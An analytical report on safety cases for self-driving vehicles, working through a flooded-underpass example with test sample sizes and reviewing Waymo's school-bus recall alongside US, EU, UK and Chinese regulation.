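UL 4600, first published as UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case that covers essentially the whole system and provides long lists of prompts for writing it. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking. It also added a requirement that occupants be able to get out safely on demand, which matters in rising water. The third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

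ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has clauses on training and test data, kinds of evidence, data from the road and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a neural network that detects stop signs in camera images. The network must detect a sign within 80 m of the car in 95 per cent of frames and locate it to within 1.2 m. It must also meet its overall accuracy target in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

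A requirement that a detector recognise floods in 95 per cent of frames would be too weak. A detector could meet it by recognising 95 out of 100 floods in every frame and missing the other five completely, if each approach to a flood contained the same number of frames. The requirement should therefore count approaches instead of frames.

Paterson and colleagues present AMLAS, a six-stage method that produces evidence for the safety case at each stage. Engineers define the neural network's role, set its requirements, check the data, train the network, verify it and then check that it still meets the requirements in the complete vehicle. AMLAS mainly covers networks trained in advance on labelled examples, not large language models. If a car uses a vision-language model to interpret rare scenes, as Waymo's does, its safety case would need further arguments for that model.

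| Document | Latest edition, mid-2026 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Triggering conditions, and a search for unknown hazards |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | A safety case for the whole system |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Requirements for AI data, testing and use on the road |
| AMLAS | Journal version, 2025 | A step-by-step method for one learned component |

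*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for automated driving at Levels 3 to 5, and that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 help cover what those standards leave out.

### A worked case for a flooded underpass

The table below sets out a safety case for an underpass with a 40 mph limit. The car can stop in 49 m and must not enter water deeper than 15 cm. The pass marks are reasonable choices rather than figures from a standard.

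ISO distinguishes between an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that is tolerable, and a validation target, a test result used to argue that the criterion is met. For the first claim, the criterion is that the car recognises more than 99 per cent of deep floods in time. The target is 299 different floods without a failure, which supports that rate with 95 per cent confidence. The other sample sizes follow from the same rule.

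| Claim | Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognises impassable water at least 49 m away | Approaches to real and purpose-built floods, with a trained driver | 299 different floods, a third of them at night | Recognition by 49 m every time | A late or missed detection |
| It responds correctly when the depth is unknown | Detected water fed to the planner without a reliable depth, then track runs | 2,995 varied simulations and 59 track runs | It stops before the water or takes another route every time | It slows down and drives in |
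| False alarms are tolerable | Drives through wet but passable underpasses | 6,290 passages | At most two needless stops, with braking no harder than 4 m/s² | A third needless stop, or one that causes a crash |
| It stays away when conditions exceed its limits | Past storms replayed through the dispatch software, some with weather data missing | Every recorded storm flood at the site, plus 59 simulated data failures | No car enters the underpass after the rain limit is reached or the data stop | A car arrives after the road has flooded |
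| It reaches a safe state if the other measures fail | Track runs that start at the water's edge or in shallow water, with no phone connection | 59 varied runs | It gets clear of the water, and the doors open on request | It waits in rising water or traps a passenger |

The first claim is the hardest to test. Researchers in Brisbane recorded water at only five sites, but a company would need 299 different floods. It could send test cars to low-lying roads during storms and create more floods on a track. If it tested only 59, it could claim a failure rate below 5 per cent, and would have to rely more on closing the underpass in rain.

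The first claim would fail at some underpasses however good the detector is. If a ramp hides the water's edge until the car is 35 m away, the car has to approach at 33 mph or less to be sure of stopping. The safety case should therefore include a line-of-sight check and a set speed for each underpass.

The San Antonio example shows why a safety case needs separate claims for recognizing a hazard and responding to it. A car with the defect that Waymo reported to NHTSA could recognize a hazard and still respond to it incorrectly.

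Simulation works well for the second claim because the planner receives descriptions of water rather than camera images. Engineers can test thousands of combinations of depth, speed and traffic without simulating reflections. They can't test an end-to-end network this way if it outputs only steering commands, so its developer would need many more real or convincingly simulated floods.

The company has to test the first and third claims with the same software and settings. Otherwise it could pass the flood test with a very sensitive detector and the false-alarm test with a less sensitive one. Twenty cars that each make six passages an hour would need only about 52 hours of rain to complete the 6,290 passages. The cars should use many underpasses, because one misleading reflection could cause a stop every time a car passes it.

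The fourth claim covers only rain, so the car still has to recognise a flood from a burst water main.

Stopping the car is not enough to satisfy the fifth claim. A car that stops short of the water but blocks the only way out for others has not reached a very safe state.

To estimate the overall risk, suppose the fleet would encounter deep water at such underpasses 100 times a year, and the weather limits prevent 80 of those encounters. At the highest failure rates the tests allow, the cars would fail to recognise 1 per cent of the remaining floods in time and respond wrongly to about another 0.1 per cent. A car in the fleet would then enter deep water about once every four and a half years. The true rate could be much higher if the storms that forecasts fail to predict in time also produce the floods that are hardest to recognise.

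### Detection results by distance and light

A single detection rate can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 floods in each of three kinds of light. The table shows how many floods it has recognised by the time the car reaches each distance from them.

| Light | By 75 m | By 49 m | By 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright day | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Dusk | 80 | 94 | 99 |
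| Night, under a bridge | 35 | 60 | 93 |

A company could truthfully report that the detector recognises 97 per cent of floods by the time the car is 25 m away. At 40 mph that is too late to stop before the water, and at night the detector has not yet recognised 40 of the 100 floods when the car needs to start braking.

Breaking down the results by kind of light also requires a larger sample. If the 299 floods are divided about equally between the three kinds of light, a perfect score shows a failure rate below 1 per cent overall but only below about 3 per cent in each kind. To show a rate below 1 per cent at night, a company needs 299 floods at night.

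Engineers can also make the conditions gradually worse until the detector fails. Hawkins describes a sign detector that meets its accuracy target until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5. That figure is of little use on the road until someone converts it into visibility in metres. For floods, engineers could vary the light level and the brightness of the reflection, then measure both at real underpasses to see how close conditions there come to the point of failure.

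### Who should collect the test data?

Hawkins recommends that people who did not develop the network create the final test data. Paterson and colleagues advise collecting this data with "an adversarial mindset" and including more difficult cases than a car would normally encounter. For an underpass, these cases might include muddy water from kerb to kerb or a reflection that matches the colour of the asphalt.

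The training and test data have to be separated by place and storm as well as by person. If pictures of one flood appear in both, a network can score well by learning to recognize that site, as one did in the Brisbane tests.

Artificial data needs particular care. In Hawkins's example, the car was meant for Britain, but its training images came from German roads and included too little heavy rain. The developers removed irrelevant signs and used generative AI to help add rain. Artificial rain may be adequate for training a network to recognise stop signs, which look much the same behind it. Adding artificial water is a weaker solution for floods, because the water is what the network has to recognise.

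### How can a company test the monitors?

A safety case that relies on monitors, such as those that check for a dirty lens or a lost weather feed, also needs evidence that those monitors work.

Suppose the detector misses 2 per cent of floods and a monitor is meant to catch 90 per cent of those misses. Together they would miss 0.2 per cent of floods. To support the 90 per cent figure with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need to test the monitor on 29 floods that the detector missed, and the monitor would have to catch all of them. At a 2 per cent miss rate, engineers would need about 1,450 floods to get 29 misses.

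Engineers therefore have to cause the failures deliberately. They can put mud on the lens, shine a lamp into the camera, cut off the weather feed or shift the map's road height by 25 cm. They should also measure how often the monitor gives false warnings, since operators may start to ignore it if there are many. Engineers can learn little from these tests about detector failures with no obvious cause, such as missing water that looks exactly like road in a clear image.

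### Learning from near misses

After launch, the company can learn from floods that its cars narrowly avoided. A near miss might be any flood that a car recognised from less than 60 m away, or any case in which a remote worker had to intervene. The safety case should set a deadline for investigating each near miss and name the person who can close the road or suspend the service.

Measuring the distance at which cars recognise water reveals a problem sooner than counting failures. Suppose this distance is normally distributed, with an average of 70 m and a standard deviation of 8 m. The car then recognises water too late, at under 49 m, in about 0.4 per cent of floods. If a software update reduces the average to 58 m, late detections rise to 13 per cent. Ten floods would be enough to reveal the 12 m drop, but would include only one or two late detections on average, and might include none.

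The company also needs information from outside sources, such as city flood sensors, calls from the public and cameras at low-lying roads, to find floods that its cars missed.

### What have companies published?

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out Waymo's overall approach to building a safety case. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether new software is ready.

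Several of the criteria apply to parts of the underpass case. One sets target rates for needless stops and stranded cars, especially near fast roads. Another measures how quickly Waymo discovers new scenarios that could cause serious injury, and a third covers monitoring after launch. Waymo can also introduce software gradually and limit the miles driven in each city. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities with different rainfall. A mileage limit would reduce the number of floods the cars encounter, but not their chance of failing at each one.

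Some of the other criteria are poorly suited to floods. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests cover conflicts that other road users start, and its predicted risk is a rate of collisions, but a car that drives into water may not collide with anyone. The broader criteria, such as hazard analysis and risk management, would have to cover floods.

The 2025 paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and they cite other Waymo papers for some of Waymo's targets. Agreement would make companies easier to compare, but Waymo could publish its own results for detecting water at different distances and light levels without waiting for it.

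Aurora publishes the structure of its safety case and some concrete operating limits, including launch limits of 25 mph for wind and 35 mph for gusts. Its lorries check their sensors for dirt and reduced range, clean them with air and washer fluid, and slow down or pull over if cleaning fails. These are the right functions for a monitor, but the description doesn't include a figure for how often the monitor misses a problem.

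Aurora also turns real encounters with debris into tests for later software. Specialists label the debris in the recordings, and engineers check whether the new version detects it. On test tracks, the company records people lying in the road, a situation it had not encountered on public roads. Aurora could use both methods for floods.

Favarò and colleagues also mention Gatik, another developer of self-driving vehicles, which has published a framework for assessing its safety case. None of these publications contains a complete set of claims, pass marks and results for a hazard like the flooded underpass. The companies may well have such evidence internally, but outsiders can't check it.

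### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who have to show that a car is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Aurora's process illustrates the risk. According to a company blog post, Aurora's safety case for driverless lorries run by customers had about 550 claims, and it assigned each claim to a team that had to produce evidence to satisfy it.

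Suppose a team tests a car at ten floods and it fails at two. The team then decides those two were outside the car's operational design domain and reports eight successes out of eight. The decision may be correct, but the success rate has risen from 80 to 100 per cent without any change to the car.

Waymo's first safeguard is to have its safety case written by people who neither developed nor run its safety methods. Favarò and colleagues write that this helps to find "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt a claim, and reduces confirmation bias. The people who run the methods check the text for accuracy, and another reviewer checks it for bias. Waymo also sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust a pass mark to fit a result. But the bias reviewer is also internal, and Waymo's own Safety Board approves the targets and the release.

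Outside review is more independent. About five months before the San Antonio flood, Waymo (2025) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme by examining policies, interviewing staff and checking that they followed the process. The audit found that the programme met an industry guideline and an international standard. It covered how Waymo manages its safety case and did not test whether the cars recognise floodwater.

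Aurora hired the safety company Edge Case for a three-month review in 2026. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole safety case, chose for itself which claims to check in detail, and concluded that hard facts supported Aurora's safety claims. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or influencing reports, but a reviewer without that connection would be more convincing.

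Checking a random sample also has limits. If a safety case has 550 claims and a reviewer picks 50 at random, the reviewer has only a 9 per cent chance of checking any particular one, such as the claim about floodwater. If ten of the claims are unsound, the reviewer has a 38 per cent chance of checking none of them. A reviewer who concentrates on the most dangerous hazards would do better.

A safety case can also answer the criticism by including the counter-evidence. In the underpass example, the last column of the table lists the results that would defeat each claim. The company should write that column before testing begins and record every failed run, along with any reason for excluding it. A reviewer could then see the two excluded floods and judge whether excluding them was fair.

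Indicators measured after launch are harder to explain away. If the company predicts in its safety case that cars will recognise water from 70 m on average and they manage only 58 m, the prediction was wrong, however well it was argued. But passengers are already in the cars by then, so the company should decide before launch how large a shortfall would make it suspend the service.

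## What do regulators require before and after deployment?

In the United States, a company doesn't have to show the federal government that its driverless cars can handle floodwater or debris before the cars carry passengers. The EU, Britain and China ask for evidence before launch, but none appears to set a standard test for floods.

### The United States

Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. A car that meets them can therefore go into service without NHTSA examining its driving software.

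After launch, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, the most serious ones within five days. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of whether companies obey the order, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025). But a car that enters a closed lane or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything may never appear in the crash reports. NHTSA opened its investigation into Waymo's behaviour around school buses after a media report about one incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged that earlier incidents were likely (NHTSA, 2025).

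Once NHTSA opens an investigation, it can demand detailed evidence from a company, much the same as a regulator would want before launch. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered, which tests the company had run, what measures it used to judge safety and which software changes it planned for the next 120 days. NHTSA has asked Tesla similar questions about driving in poor visibility. Failing to answer can cost a company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million.

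States can add their own conditions. California requires permits for driverless testing and commercial service, and its Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict them, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Revised rules that the department drafted in 2025 would require a safety case and, for ordinary cars, 50,000 test miles at each stage. If a car meets a deep flood once every million miles on average, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of meeting one in 50,000 miles.

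Washington, DC, still requires a human driver in test cars. A bill there would allow driverless testing and then a limited passenger service by 2028, with at most 800 vehicles across all operators, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026).

### What changed in 2026?

Federal officials have begun work on standards for self-driving cars' driving ability. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said the agency would seek comments on a set of "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure them, and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). The US Department of Transportation's national strategy, published in September, promises the first such standards. Meanwhile, NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in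 driverless cars.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require a safety case for every version of an automated driving system before sale. The safety case would cover the sensors, the operational design domain (ODD), the hazard analysis and the company's performance claims, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which listed the bill as still in committee.

A company can be required to write a safety case without having to get it approved. Under a proposed federal bill, companies would have to make the case available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft did not require companies to submit it routinely, Smart Cities Dive reports. A substitute text from Representative Gus Bilirakis, *Amendment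 in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), has sections on new safety requirements and on testing, but no section title mentions a safety case, so it is unclear how much of the original requirement would survive.

### How do other systems compare?

| System | Evidence before driverless service | Who checks it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | None on driving ability | Nobody before launch | Competency standards planned |
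| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety argument, audit of the company, track and road tests | National approval authorities and their test services | In force |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Safety case, audit and tests | National approval authorities | Due to take effect in 2027 at the earliest |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the car drives itself safely and legally | Department for Transport and its agencies | Full scheme due in 2027, with permits for earlier pilots |
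| China's national pilot and city permits | Tests, a safety assessment and staged trials | National ministries and city governments | Trials, with national rules still developing |

The EU's tests cover debris and phantom braking in a simple form. They include an object that blocks the lane and a harmless one, such as a manhole cover, that should not make the car brake hard. For deep water, the evidence depends on the manufacturer's own hazard analysis and on how closely the approval authority questions it.

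Regulation 2022/1426 also suggests a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-failure rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to support that rate with 95 per cent confidence. At 25 mph, this is 750 million miles, nearly three times the driverless distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. The manufacturer therefore has to rely partly on simulation and argument.

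The original EU rules allow approval only for small series, up to 1,500 passenger cars of a type each year. This cap limits how many cars a shared software error can affect. The European Commission has planned to relax the cap in stages, starting with automated parking. EU approval does not override national traffic law, so an operator may still need local permission to run a taxi service.

The planned UN regulation would go beyond the existing lane-keeping rules to cover driverless cars, and would require monitoring after launch. The final vote was scheduled for June 2026. Countries then have six months to object, so the regulation would take effect in about January 2027 if it stayed on schedule. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States and China, which do not use the UN's approval system.

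In Britain, the safety principles under the 2024 Act must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company that withholds or falsifies safety information may be committing a crime, and the government can suspend an authorisation after launch. A careful driver turns back from deep water, but the standard is useful for floods only if the assessor asks for separate results on them.

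Before a restricted road trial, China's national pilot requires carmakers and operators to test their vehicles and assess hazards that can arise when no part has failed. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars under the pilot, for particular roads and at limited speeds. Driverless taxis such as Baidu's work mainly under city permits, which typically loosen restrictions in stages. The Chongqing pit accident and the mass stoppage of Baidu taxis show that staged permits still need to be backed by evidence from the road.

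### What went wrong around school buses?

Waymo's school-bus recall is a good test of a system that relies on fixing faults after launch. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for these buses but then drove on while children could still be crossing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus, and move. As in the San Antonio flood, the system had recognised the hazard but responded wrongly.

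Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after finishing. In the filing, Waymo mentions "successful validation" but gives no number of tests or failure rate. US procedure did not require Waymo to prove to NHTSA that the fix worked before installing it.

Tanya Topka, who runs the defects office at the regulator NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka). The school district in Austin wanted Waymo to stop driving during school-run hours, but Waymo refused. It believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

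Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but the Austin district had already counted 19 violations by 20 November (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, the other seven violations either had another cause or had not yet been linked to the defect. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had a different cause.

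The district complains in its letter that five violations came after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the rollout had only begun that day and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

Later violations are harder to explain. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin had issued its 20th citation by 1 December. In early December, Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven of the district's buses. More violations followed, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January.

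One of these incidents had a clearly different cause. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)). Even if the November fix worked exactly as Waymo described, it might not have prevented this.

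Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are an imperfect standard. *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (Fox 7 Austin, 2026) reports that the Austin district has issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers and 24 to Waymo. If the two counts cover the same period, Waymo would do worse than other drivers unless its cars made up at least one in 300 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (Koopman, 2026) calls Waymo's performance "shockingly bad compared to human drivers".

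The district also points out that about 98 per cent of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Waymo received 24 citations spread over many cars, which could be counted as one driver's repeat offences or as first offences by many drivers. For judging a software fix, it makes more sense to treat the fleet as one driver, because the cars share the software that the fix was meant to correct.

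### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo had reported the remedy complete.

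That doesn't by itself show that the fix failed, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 buses in 13 school weeks before the fix and 30 in 30 school weeks after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about a third. NHTSA marked its total count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

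NHTSA's definition of an incident is also broader than the recalled defect. It includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load passengers, and passing a bus because of a remote worker's mistake. In its query, NHTSA will therefore have to separate incidents caused by the old defect from those with other causes.

Austin's figures are weak evidence of some early improvement. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week before the fix and five in the eight weeks after it. If six of those eight were school weeks, the rate fell to about 0.8 a week. But even if the underlying rate had not changed, there was about a 12 per cent chance of five violations or fewer.

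In its reply to the query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. If schools kept running their cameras and issuing citations, the lack of citations is good evidence that the behaviour improved. At 0.8 violations a week, there would have been about 19 in Austin alone over the roughly 24 school weeks between March and early November.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of the November remedy. Waymo reported that fix complete almost four months before March, so a later change in software, remote assistance or operations may explain the improvement. Waymo's cars could also have passed buses without receiving a citation. Waymo found the first event it traced to the defect through its own monitoring, and that event led to no citation.

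### What proof should a remedy need?

A company should first reproduce the failure with the old software, then run the same scenes through the new version. For the school-bus defect, the bus in those scenes must stay stopped long enough for the software to treat the bus as an obstacle. A test that checks only whether the car stops for a bus would miss the defect, because many of the affected cars did stop.

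The proof should also cover other causes of the same bad outcome. For school buses, these include a remote worker's wrong answer, an unfamiliar pattern of lights and an approach from a side street, as in the Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation. For the flood recall, the proof likewise needs to show that cars stop for potentially impassable water.

Finally, the company should publish the number of failures alongside the number of encounters. Waymo told a local news station that its cars navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Suppose the number is 3,000 and the old software failed in one encounter in 1,000. To show a tenfold improvement with 95 per cent confidence, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, which would take ten school weeks. If there were one failure, it would need about 47,000 encounters, or 16 weeks. NHTSA could have set such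 a target in November 2025 and had the result by spring.

Someone outside the company should check the count of failures. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so Waymo could compare its logs with the district's recordings. If the cameras caught 20 violations and Waymo's monitoring had flagged only 15, the monitoring would be missing about a quarter. Floods are harder to check this way because few roads have cameras that would record them, so checking a flood remedy would have to rely more on track tests.

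The evidence also needs updating with each release, because an ordinary update created the school-bus defect in a feature that had previously worked, and another could bring it back. Waymo supports further discussion of how recall procedures should treat software that changes over time, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). One sensible change would be to require companies to repeat the remedy's tests on each release and report any later version that fails.

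### Approval first or evidence from the road?

In testimony to Congress, Brooks (2026) objected that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would allow commercial service without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. The case for more scrutiny before launch is strongest for hazards that developers already know about, such as flooded roads and stopped school buses. Passengers and children have not agreed to help test whether the software can handle them. Brooks also warned that the draft limited reporting to crashes, which would leave regulators with little evidence from near misses.

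The US government has mostly preferred to let companies launch first and to intervene when problems appear. Its planned competency standards would change this somewhat, but Morrison wants objective tests that let a manufacturer know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, rather than a regulator's judgement of a long safety case. Objective tests are quicker and treat companies alike. But a developer who knows the exact flood on the test track can tune the software to it, so the regulator would need to vary the test.

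Waymo defends its approach with its injury record. If its figures are right, its cars are in about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. A six-month halt to a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would then lead to about 320 more injury crashes, if people drove the same miles instead. A six-month delay to a new service that would drive 100,000 miles a week would lead to about eight. Requiring approval before launch, while a fleet is small, would therefore lead to far fewer extra crashes than halting the fleet to get the same evidence after it has grown.

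Neither proof before launch nor evidence from the road is enough on its own. A regulator can require a company to prove before launch that its car stops for deep water, but can't list every hazard in advance. Evidence from the road can reveal hazards that nobody listed, provided the company has to report incidents that end without a crash. In the US, NHTSA opened its query into the school-bus fix almost a year after Waymo had finished installing it, and the cars carried passengers throughout.
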